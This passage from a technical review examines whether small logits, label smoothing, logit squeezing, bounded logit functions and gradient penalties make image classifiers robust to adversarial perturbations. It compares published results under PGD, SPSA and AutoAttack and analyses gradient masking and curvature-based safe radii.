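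$$p_y \nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max} \nabla_x \log p_{\max}$$

The first term lowers the true class's probability, and the second raises the probability of the leading wrong class. Xie and colleagues report that the attack beat other individual attacks on highly ranked models from *RobustBench*, all adversarially trained. On a network with very large logits, this gradient would vanish just as the cross-entropy gradient does. At a margin of about 7.6, where the PC loss stops acting, the gradient is small but still usable, because the attack uses only the sign of each component.

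### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Other researchers have tested more directly whether small logits make a network robust. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced logit squeezing, which trains the network on the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the norm of the logits. Since the difference between two logits is at most √2 times the l2 norm of all the logits, squeezing them also keeps every margin small.

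Label smoothing gets a similar result by changing the target probabilities. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the target is $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ for the true class and $\alpha/K$ for each of the others. The cross-entropy is then lowest at a finite margin:

$$a_y - a_j = \log \frac{1 - \alpha + \alpha/K}{\alpha/K}$$

For ten classes, the best margin is 3.7 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.42 at $\alpha = 0.95$, the strongest smoothing that Shafahi and colleagues used.

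In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, neither label smoothing nor logit squeezing worked by itself. On MNIST, networks trained with only one of them had 0.00% accuracy under 40-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.3. Accuracy was about 11% when random Gaussian noise alone was added to the training images, 76.8% when noise was combined with label smoothing, and 79.1% when it was combined with logit squeezing. The researchers suggest that the penalties flatten the network only at the training images, and that noise extends the effect to the images around them.

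On CIFAR-10, they reported that a squeezed network trained with noise had 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 48.8% under twenty steps of PGD on the logits, compared with 87.3% and 46.9% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, a squeezed network had 26.0% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD, compared with 16.5% for a network adversarially trained with only two PGD steps.

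Shafahi and colleagues also checked for masking. An attack allowed to change pixels without limit reduced a squeezed CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero, as expected without masking. Under the usual limit, nine random restarts lowered its accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%. Increasing the number of steps from twenty to a thousand had a larger effect, lowering accuracy under the attack on the logits from 49.7% to 40.9%. They acknowledge that the network is less robust than an adversarially trained one under such strong attacks.

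Measured robustness also depended on the loss used in the attack. One heavily smoothed network had 46.8% accuracy under PGD on the cross-entropy but 19.3% under PGD on the logits, so an evaluation with only the first attack would have overstated its robustness by at least 27 points.

### More steps and more restarts

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) had already given reason to doubt such results. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks with Kannan and colleagues' techniques, because the original networks trained with logit squeezing were not public. They added Gaussian noise, as Kannan and colleagues had done, and searched for the most damaging PGD settings. The perturbation limits were 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255, twice the usual size, for CIFAR-10.

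| Accuracy (%) | Default PGD | Longer PGD, larger steps | The same with many restarts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 54.1 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 11.8 |

The squeezed CIFAR-10 network looks more robust than the adversarially trained one under the attack's default settings, but less robust when the attack uses 400 steps and 100 restarts. On MNIST, the strongest attack used 10,000 restarts and lowered the squeezed network's accuracy from 70.6% to 5.0%, while the adversarially trained network lost about seven percentage points.

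Mosbach and colleagues found the cause by plotting the loss around individual images. The squeezed networks' loss had many local peaks, and PGD stops climbing when it reaches one, even if there is a higher point elsewhere within the perturbation limit. On MNIST, the larger steps were 50/255, about two thirds of that limit, which let the attack jump between peaks. Restarts give it new starting points, but for some images only a few of the 10,000 led to an adversarial example.

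The squeezed MNIST network kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, more than ten times its accuracy under the strongest PGD attack. Like PGD, SPSA climbs a slope, though an estimated one, so it can get stuck on the same peaks. In the evidence on the PC loss, SPSA was also weaker than PGD on Li and colleagues' MNIST network, but this does not show that the network was robust.

Mosbach and colleagues published a year before Shafahi and colleagues, so they did not test the later networks. Those networks used much stronger squeezing, and Shafahi and colleagues' plots of the loss around eight CIFAR-10 images look smooth. But the later networks were tested with nine restarts, a milder test than the 100 that Mosbach and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

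### Bounding the logits with a function

*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) makes large logits impossible by passing the last layer's outputs through a bounded function before softmax, whereas a penalty only discourages them. An obvious choice is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose output is always between −1 and 1. Multiplying that output by a constant $\gamma$ keeps the margin below $2\gamma$ for every image.

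Capping the margin did not make the networks robust. Kanai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with various constraints and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Applying tanh kept the logits small, but the networks remained vulnerable when the inputs to tanh were large. Raising the correct class's input always lowers the cross-entropy, because tanh keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it. A cap alone is also not enough because tanh preserves the order of its inputs. Adding it to a trained network would cap every margin without changing any prediction or decision boundary.

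Kanai and colleagues designed a bounded logit function that rises to about 1.2 at an input of 2.4 and then falls back toward 1. Pushing the input past the peak would not reduce the cross-entropy loss, so both the inputs and the outputs stay small. Networks with this function also had smaller weights, as measured by the average l-infinity operator norm of their convolution layers, which was 11.2 instead of 19.6. This norm limits how much a layer can amplify a change.

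The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without adversarial training. The two PGD versions are from AutoAttack, and Kanai and colleagues ran each with five restarts.

| Accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | Logit squeezing | Label smoothing | Bounded logit function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 0.3 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| Square Attack | 0.3 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.7 |
| PGD version, cross-entropy | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
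| PGD version, margin ratio, aimed at chosen wrong classes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 0.0% accuracies in the last row undermine Kanai and colleagues' argument that these methods do more than obscure gradients. They base that argument on accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. They tuned each method separately for each attack, so 0.0% is the best result among all the settings they tried. The small logits made random search harder, but a better attack could still find adversarial images. The results were also 0.0% with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, even though its accuracy under Square Attack was 38.4% with label smoothing.

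Results on MNIST give some support for keeping logits small. With perturbations limited to 0.15, half the usual limit, label smoothing raised a small network's accuracy under targeted PGD from 44.2% to 61.7%, while adversarial training raised it to 91.9%.

Adding the methods to adversarial training made little difference on CIFAR-10. Under the same targeted attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 46.1% accuracy with plain cross-entropy, 47.4% with logit squeezing, 47.6% with label smoothing and 46.2% with the bounded function. For the larger network, accuracy ranged from 51.0% to 52.0%, with plain cross-entropy at 51.6%. Kanai and colleagues trained each network in this comparison once per setting and chose the settings using the test images, so differences of about one point could easily be due to chance.

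## What do the experiments that penalise gradients directly show?

Kanai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with small logits alone, and their strongest attack reduced every network's accuracy to zero. Penalties on the gradient itself have done better. One came within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet, but it penalises the gradient of the loss rather than the margin. Researchers have mostly tested penalties on margin gradients against weak attacks, or against strong ones only in combination with adversarial training.

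### Cross-Lipschitz regularisation

In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko measured robustness as the average l2 size of the perturbation needed to change a prediction. Their attack linearises the network at the image, finds the smallest perturbation that makes two classes tie while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, and uses a binary search to reach the actual decision boundary. For networks with one hidden layer, they also computed the guarantee from their theorem.

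These networks had 1,024 hidden units and used softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. Hein and Andriushchenko compared their penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They repeated the comparison with rotated and cropped training images, and with adversarial images in half of each batch.

On MNIST, the penalty raised both the attack distance and the guarantee, with similar or lower test error. Masking cannot inflate the guarantee, so this gain is real, though the networks were small. For one image of a handwritten 1, the attack needed a perturbation of size 2.6 to change the penalised network's prediction, compared with 1.2 with weight decay and 1.1 with dropout. The penalised network's perturbed image looked like something between a 1 and an 8, so predicting "8" was defensible. The other two perturbed images still clearly showed a 1.

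On CIFAR-10 with augmented training images, the penalty gave good test error and larger attack distances, but the guarantees were not significantly better. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that a network with one hidden layer was too poor a classifier for this dataset. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, dropout matched the penalty's attack distances and was clearly more accurate.

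They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The attack distances were two to three times as long as with weight decay or dropout, but accuracy was slightly lower and training took ten times as long. They had no guarantee for a network this deep, so the only evidence of robustness comes from an attack that takes its direction from the gradient at the original image, the same gradient the penalty had reduced. A stronger attack might have found much shorter distances.

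### The hinge on the radius

Elsayed and colleagues tested their hinge on a small MNIST network, a 58-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and the Inception v3 network for ImageNet. They often applied it at hidden layers too, taking the gradient with respect to that layer's activations instead of the pixels. On MNIST, this worked better than applying it at the input alone. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same on all three datasets, and a training step on ImageNet took about 1.6 times as long as with cross-entropy.

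The experiments used two attacks, FGSM and an iterative version of it. Each attack targeted either the network under test or an ordinary network, whose adversarial images were then reused on the network under test. At a limit of 0.1, the ordinary MNIST network classified 67% of the reused images correctly, and the best hinge network classified 90% correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on reused images rose by about 14 percentage points at the same limit. On ImageNet, accuracy under FGSM rose from 33% to 44%.

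The ImageNet baseline shows that the attack was weak. An undefended network still classified a third of the images correctly at a perturbation limit of 0.1, or 25.5/255, which is more than six times the usual limit. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports 0.00% accuracy for an ordinarily trained ImageNet network under AutoAttack at only 1/255.

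Elsayed and colleagues also set the hinge's targets for CIFAR-10 very high, between 5,000 and 20,000 at both the input and the hidden layers. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, two CIFAR-10 images can differ by at most 3,072 in the l1 norm, 55 in l2 and 1 in l-infinity. The hinge at the input could then reach zero only if the first-order radius overestimated the true distance to the boundary. A larger estimate therefore kept lowering the loss, whether or not the boundary moved.

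### A retest with AutoAttack

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested variants of this hinge on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network and a limit of 8/255. They applied the hinge only at the input and only to the competing class with the highest logit. Like Elsayed and colleagues, they treated the gradient norm in the denominator as a constant when updating the weights.

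They compared it with dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), a 2023 method by Xu and colleagues that also enlarges the distance to the boundary. DyART differs in several ways. It begins with a "burn-in" of ordinary training. It then measures the distance $R$ to the boundary by running the FAB attack, and for each correctly classified image closer than a target $\gamma$ it adds the loss

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha R}$$

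A "soft" boundary uses a smooth maximum over all the competing logits instead of the highest one, so one search covers every class. DyART also has a formula for how the distance changes with the network's weights, so the update does not have to treat any part of the distance as constant.

Brooks and colleagues added most of these components to the hinge, separately or in combination. The table gives the version of each that did best against PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

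| Accuracy (%) | No attack | PGD version, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge on the radius | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, weight 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, weight 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB distance | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB distance and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
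| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The exponential variant has only 0.13% accuracy under AutoAttack, although it would look much more robust than DyART if tested only with the cross-entropy attack. This is probably because training treats the gradient norm in the denominator as a constant. An update that ignores how this norm depends on the weights can increase the logit margins and their slopes together. The larger logits weaken the cross-entropy attack without moving the decision boundary. Brooks and colleagues don't report the logit sizes needed to confirm this explanation.

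Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential loss both help robustness, but only their results under the cross-entropy attack support this. Even there, the exponential shape probably contributed little. With DyART's settings, $\alpha = 3$ and $\gamma = 16/255$, the loss is only 1.2 times as steep for an image at the boundary as for one at the target distance. If they kept those settings in their variants, the jump to 49.26% came from raising the weight from 25 to 1,000. They never tried a weight above 25 with the plain hinge.

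The conclusion about the weight update is better supported, because only DyART had both the exact formula and substantial accuracy under AutoAttack. But no variant added just the formula to the hinge, so other differences may also have contributed. Replacing adversarial training with DyART would not save much computation, because DyART runs an attack during training to find the boundary.

### Penalising the logit gradients

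Liu and Chan trained a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both with ReLU. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under PGD. The attack used 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 0.1 on MNIST, and 10 steps and a limit of 0.031 on CIFAR-10. For weight decay, large-margin softmax (a loss that rewards wider separation at the output) and adversarial training, the table gives the setting that did best under attack.

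| Accuracy (%) | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 96.54 | 48.41 | 55.77 | 4.19 |
| Large-margin softmax | 98.00 | 60.59 | 55.06 | 4.90 |
| Penalty on all logit gradients | 97.50 | 87.56 | 69.78 | 16.37 |
| Penalty on one weighted average | 98.44 | 77.09 | 71.09 | 15.05 |
| Adversarial training | 98.68 | 92.62 | 63.59 | 32.58 |

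On MNIST the full penalty came close to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it reached only half of adversarial training's accuracy under attack, though its accuracy on unaltered images was six percentage points higher. PGD was the only attack in these tests, so the true robust accuracies could be lower.

The penalty also flattened the MNIST network more at training images, where the average first-order radius was 4.41, than at test images, where it was 2.24. The test radius was close to the 2.34 for adversarial training, but the penalised network was five points less accurate under PGD. Part of that gap may arise because PGD works under an l-infinity limit while the radius is an l2 distance, but a similar slope at the image evidently did not give the same protection.

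When Liu and Chan combined the weighted-average penalty with adversarial training, they computed the penalty at the perturbed images and evaluated the models with AutoAttack. They also tested the penalty with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that fits the labels on unaltered images and penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed version. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.031, with a loss-gradient penalty for comparison.

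| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | No penalty | Loss-gradient penalty | Liu and Chan's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 46.90 | 46.52 | 47.94 |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 48.56 | 48.48 | 48.86 |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10 | 50.31 | 50.42 | 52.20 |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19 | 52.41 | 52.73 |

The penalty improved every combination by 0.3 to 1.9 points, and it improved three further variants of adversarial training by similar amounts. The WideResNet gained 1.9 points but lost 1.6 points on unaltered images.

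These gains are consistent but small, and Liu and Chan give one figure for each without saying how much it varies between training runs. They also tuned their own penalty with a grid search but left the loss-gradient penalty at its default settings. The two largest gains in the table came at a temperature of 40, where the penalty mostly measures the slope that all logits share, so it is unclear whether larger radii produced the improvement.

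Another of Liu and Chan's comparisons shows why the choice of attack matters. Hypersphere embedding, which normalises the last layer's weights and inputs, raised the WideResNet's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 52.3% to 59.8%, compared with 54.6% for their penalty. Under AutoAttack, hypersphere embedding's accuracy was 51.9%, slightly lower than their penalty's.

### The loss gradient on ImageNet

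The best large-scale result for a gradient penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who trained Swin-B, an image transformer, on ImageNet with cross-entropy plus the l1 norm of the loss gradient. They used double backpropagation and computed both terms on training images without adversarial perturbations. They started from a network that had already been through ordinary training and trained it for another 100 epochs. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same architecture from a similar starting point, with three PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three limits.

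| | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the gradient penalty reaches 92% of the accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation per batch. Training with the penalty takes about two and a half times as long as ordinary training. At smaller limits the two methods have nearly equal accuracy, though adversarial training might do better if it were run for those limits. At larger limits, up to 32/255, adversarial training is more accurate under 100-step PGD, always by less than ten percentage points.

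A stronger penalty narrows the gap a little. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered the cross-entropy weight correspondingly. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 52.48%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to about 76%.

The adversarially trained network has large loss gradients at nearly all misclassified images, whereas the penalised network has small ones at many. This fits the formula for the loss gradient, which gives the penalty its full strength where the true class has a low probability. Some of the penalty's effect is therefore wasted, because flattening the network around a misclassified image does not improve robust accuracy.

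On CIFAR-10 the penalty also came close to adversarial training, but the baseline was weak. With a version of ResNet-18 and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% on unaltered images, compared with 42.05% and 69.81% for adversarial training. Liu and Chan's adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 46.90% and 83.39%, so the real gap under AutoAttack is probably closer to seven points than two and a half.

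### ReLU and smooth activations

Earlier researchers had used similar penalties without comparable success on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function. Swin uses GELU, which is shaped roughly like ReLU but is smooth.

To test this, they took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. This reduced accuracy to 0%, so they retrained both modified networks, along with an unmodified ReLU version, for three epochs. They then trained copies of all three for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. The AutoAttack limit was again 4/255.

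| Accuracy (%) | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by more than 23 points with the penalty, but by less than two with adversarial training. With either smooth activation, models trained with the penalty came within three points of adversarially trained models in robust accuracy and were slightly more accurate on unaltered images.

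Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the slopes of a ReLU network jump at the kinks, so gradient descent on a gradient norm is not guaranteed to work. The slopes are also constant between kinks, so the penalty at an image contains no information about the slopes beyond the nearest kink.

The ReLU network failed to train, classifying only 17% of unaltered images correctly. The comparison used a single penalty strength for all three activations. A weaker penalty would probably have left the ReLU network more accurate, as it did for Liu and Chan's small ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore shows that ReLU networks fail to train with a penalty strong enough to rival adversarial training, at least with this training procedure.

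The gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training. Even with smooth activations, accuracy collapsed in the same way when the initial learning rate was too high or when the optimiser was not adaptive, meaning that it did not adjust the step size for each weight. This sensitivity to training settings may also have contributed to the disappointing results of earlier studies.

### Checks for gradient masking

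A network trained to have a small loss gradient is an obvious candidate for masking, but the ImageNet network shows none of the reversals found in the margin-cap experiments:

- AutoAttack left 51.58% accuracy and 100-step PGD about 54%. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding two further attacks raised it by 0.08.
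- Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network left 63.59%, so the network's own gradients were the better guide, as they should be.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the limit grew.
- Using the l2 direction for each step, while keeping the l-infinity limit, left 65%. The direction suited to the limit should do more damage, and it did.

AutoAttack also includes attacks that do not use the loss gradient, which the penalty had reduced. A future attack could still lower the figure, but these tests agree, so a collapse like that of the hinge variants is unlikely.

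To first order, training on FGSM images is nearly the same as penalising the loss gradient, but the two methods behave differently at 4/255. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network on FGSM images, it collapsed after epoch 43. At epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The network trained with the explicit penalty did not collapse.

### How these results compare with the records

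In a 2024 version of the RobustBench ranking, the top CIFAR-10 model had 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.27% on unaltered images. It was trained on 50 million synthetic images in addition to the usual data. For ImageNet at 4/255, the best result that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list is 59.56%, with 78.53% on unaltered images. That model is an adversarially trained Swin-L, a larger version of their network. RobustBench still accepts new models, so the current records may be higher.

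The loss-gradient penalty is eight points below these figures on ImageNet and more than 31 points below them on CIFAR-10. Much of the CIFAR-10 gap is due to network size and additional training data. With the same network and data, the penalty trails adversarial training by about three to five points on ImageNet.

Adding the penalty to adversarial training barely raised the best accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their adversarially trained Swin-B for one more epoch with the penalty computed at perturbed images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.12% to 56.49%.

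### Do the ImageNet results apply to margin gradients?

A network can shrink its loss gradient by becoming more confident, without becoming less sensitive to changes in its input. The AutoAttack results show that this is not mainly how the gradient shrank on ImageNet, because confidence alone would not have protected the network against attacks on the logits.

The label smoothing in the training recipe may have helped. With a thousand classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the cross-entropy is lowest at a margin of about 9.1, where the wrong classes together have 10% of the probability. Inflating the logits beyond that point would raise the cross-entropy, so the penalty had to reduce the slopes instead. A penalty on margin gradients would not need label smoothing for this purpose, because it already discourages large logits.

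The ImageNet experiment makes it plausible that a margin-gradient penalty could work at the same scale, but it does not test one. Penalising only the gradient of the margin over the runner-up class would take about the same computation, while penalising the margin gradients for all competing classes would take far more.

In one experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues picked a class at random for each image, favouring probable classes, and trained the gradient of its logit to line up with the edges in the image. The training term depends only on the gradient's direction, not its size. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% on unaltered images, so shaping a logit's gradient at unperturbed images can produce substantial robustness on ImageNet. When they tried the same with the loss gradient, training failed to align it with the edges and the network gained no robustness.

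Liu and Chan's small networks and Elsayed and colleagues' MNIST network used ReLU, so the activation results suggest that these older experiments may understate what a margin-gradient penalty can do. Hein and Andriushchenko's gains on MNIST, the only ones backed by a guarantee, came from networks with a smooth activation. None of these experiments penalised margin gradients in a network with smooth activations, without adversarial training, and then tested it with AutoAttack.

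## When does a small gradient at the training image fail to protect its neighbourhood?

The penalties in those experiments mostly measure a gradient at one point, the training image. An attack moves away from that point, and whether the prediction flips depends on the slopes along its path. A small gradient at the image can therefore fail to protect the neighbourhood because the margin steepens a short distance away or, if training penalised the loss gradient, because the margin is steep at the image even though the loss hardly changes.

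### A safe radius that allows for curvature

Let $m$ be the margin over a competing class at the image $x$, and $g$ the dual norm of its margin gradient there. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, so that for every nearby point $z$

$$\|\nabla m_j(z) - \nabla m_j(x)\|_q \le \beta\,\|z - x\|_p$$

After a fraction $t$ of a perturbation of size $r$, the gradient norm is at most $g + \beta t r$. Adding up the slopes along the line, as in the proof of the exact guarantee, gives

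$$m_j(x+\delta) \ \ge\ m - \int_0^1 (g + \beta t r)\, r \, dt \ =\ m - g r - \frac{\beta r^2}{2}$$

The prediction cannot flip to this class until the right-hand side reaches zero, so the safe radius solves

$$g r + \frac{\beta r^2}{2} = m, \qquad r = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2\beta m}}{\beta}$$

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for margins that have second derivatives. Its $\beta$ is the largest norm of the Hessian, the table of those derivatives, within a ball of radius $R$, and the guaranteed radius cannot exceed $R$. The printed theorem measures the gradient in the same norm as the perturbation, but it should use the dual norm, as the proof does. The two norms are the same for l2.

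With $m = 2$, $g = 4$ and $\beta = 8$, the safe radius is $(-4 + \sqrt{48})/8$, or about 0.37, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.5. These three numbers cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a margin that falls as $2 - 4t - 4t^2$ in one direction is consistent with all three and reaches zero at 0.37. The guarantee based on the largest gradient in a ball gives only 0.31, since it applies the steepest slope to the whole path.

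The table shows what a gradient penalty can and cannot achieve when the margin stays at 2.

| Gradient norm $g$ | Rate of change $\beta$ | First-order radius | Second-order bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 8 | unlimited | 0.71 |

Halving the gradient doubles the first-order radius but raises the guarantee only from 0.37 to 0.50. If training halves the gradient by making the margin curve more sharply, so that $\beta$ triples, the guarantee falls from 0.37 to 0.33. Even with a gradient of zero, the guarantee covers only a limited distance.

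Finlay and Oberman derived a related bound that needs no second derivatives. They replace the curvature term with $\omega(r)$, the largest error of the linear approximation over perturbations of size up to $r$. The prediction is safe if $g r + \omega(r) \le m$, so a robust network needs a small linearisation error as well as a large margin and a small gradient. Their finite-difference penalty can measure this error only very close to the image.

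### Flat at the image and steep beside it

Suppose the margin depends on the distance $t$ moved in one direction:

$$m(t) = 2\cos(5\pi t)$$

At the image the margin is 2 and its slope is zero, so a penalty on the margin gradient is zero and the first-order radius is infinite. But the margin reaches zero at $t = 0.1$, a fifth of the usual l2 limit for CIFAR-10, and by then its slope has grown to 31. The curvature is at most 493, so the second-order bound gives a safe radius of 0.09.

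CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a flexible network can be flat at those images and change rapidly between them. A penalty at the training images does not prevent this. Some of the earlier results look like milder forms of the same problem. With Liu and Chan's penalty, their MNIST network had an average first-order radius about twice as large at training images as at test images. In Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST experiments, logit squeezing gave no robustness until they added random noise to the training images, which applies the training terms at points around each image.

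Strong curvature can also defeat an attack when the gradient at the image is large. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several CIFAR-10 networks. The loss rose quickly and stayed high for an undefended network, and rose much less for a robust one. For networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so a single large step overshot the peak. This is how a network trained on FGSM images can resist FGSM and still have no accuracy under PGD. The size of the gradient at the image is therefore a poor test for masking, since it can be large or small in a masked network.

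In other cases the loss surface is so rough that a single gradient reveals little about the loss nearby. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss of a defence that adds random noise to several resized copies of the image. The plot was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the randomness. AutoAttack left this defence with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack that averaged gradients over many random draws, and used a plain average in place of the step that combines the network's layers, left it with 11%.

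### Why ReLU gives the penalty a poor signal

In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where the slopes jump. No finite $\beta$ bounds the rate at which the slope changes at a kink, so the second-order bound does not apply. Finlay and Oberman warn that such a network can rise steeply after a very small perturbation even where its local gradients are small.

The jumps also affect training. Consider a margin with a single kink:

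$$m(t) = 2 - 40\max\{0,\ t - 0.05\}$$

The margin's slope is zero at the image and −40 beyond $t = 0.05$, and the prediction flips at $t = 0.1$. A gradient penalty at the image is zero, and so are its derivatives with respect to the steep slope and the position of the kink. The penalty therefore does nothing to flatten the steep piece or move it farther away. The usual finite-difference step of 0.01 is too short to reach the kink.

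A smooth activation helps because it starts to bend before the kink. If softplus with a sharpness of 20 replaces the ReLU in this example, the slope at the image is already −10.8, and the penalty can reduce it by flattening the piece beyond the kink. With a sharpness of 100, the slope is only −0.27, so the signal weakens as softplus approaches ReLU. This fits Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' finding that smooth activations were decisive for their ImageNet penalty.

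Bounding the gradient at the training image can still make a ReLU network more robust, because the image may lie on different linear pieces at different training steps, and flattening one piece often changes weights that its neighbours share. Liu and Chan's ReLU networks did gain some robustness.

### A confident network hides its slopes from the loss

The loss gradient also has a weakness that does not depend on curvature. It shrinks as the network grows more confident, even if the decision boundary does not move. This is called saturation.

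In the earlier two-class example, the margin at the image is 20, its slope is 40 and the boundary is 0.5 away. If the margin is linear, the size of the loss gradient is nearly zero at the image and only 0.7 at a distance of 0.4, but it exceeds 20 just past the boundary. Almost all of the rise in the loss happens near the boundary and beyond it, so a gradient penalty computed at the image does not measure it.

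A gradient penalty depends on the size of the gradient, so it weakens gradually as confidence grows. The FGSM and PGD attacks use only the sign of each gradient component, so a tiny gradient can still guide them. They fail when rounding sets the gradient to zero or removes part of it. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class margin above about 17 makes the computed $p_y$ exactly one, and the true logit's contribution to the gradient vanishes. Zhang and colleagues list such saturation among the known causes of gradient masking. Defensive distillation had this flaw, and Weng and colleagues note that an attack on the logits avoids it.

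### Small margins can also mislead PGD

A network can have a small loss gradient without being overconfident. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi et al., 2022) measures margins and gradients for several forms of adversarial training that concentrate on images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT gives an image more weight in the loss if PGD needs few steps to change the network's prediction. MAIL bases the weight on the gap between the true class's probability and the highest probability among the other classes. MMA adjusts the size of the perturbation for each image.

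Their own method, SOVR, replaces cross-entropy with another loss for the images with the smallest margins, 40% of each batch in this experiment:

$$-a_y + \sum_k \log(1 + e^{a_k})$$

In a simplified model where training moves the logits directly, this loss provably ends up making margins twice as large as cross-entropy does. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with the loss used for every image, margins were 1.87 times as large.

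The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three training runs. The margins are for perturbed training images at the end of training, while the accuracies are for test images at the epoch that did best under PGD.

| Training method | Average margin | PGD, cross-entropy (%) | PGD, logit difference (%) | SPSA (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3.66 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
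| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| MMA | −0.56 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 37.2 |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 49.4 |

GAIRAT appears almost ten points more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD on the cross-entropy, but is ten points less robust under AutoAttack. SOVR has the lowest accuracy in the table under this PGD attack and the highest under AutoAttack.

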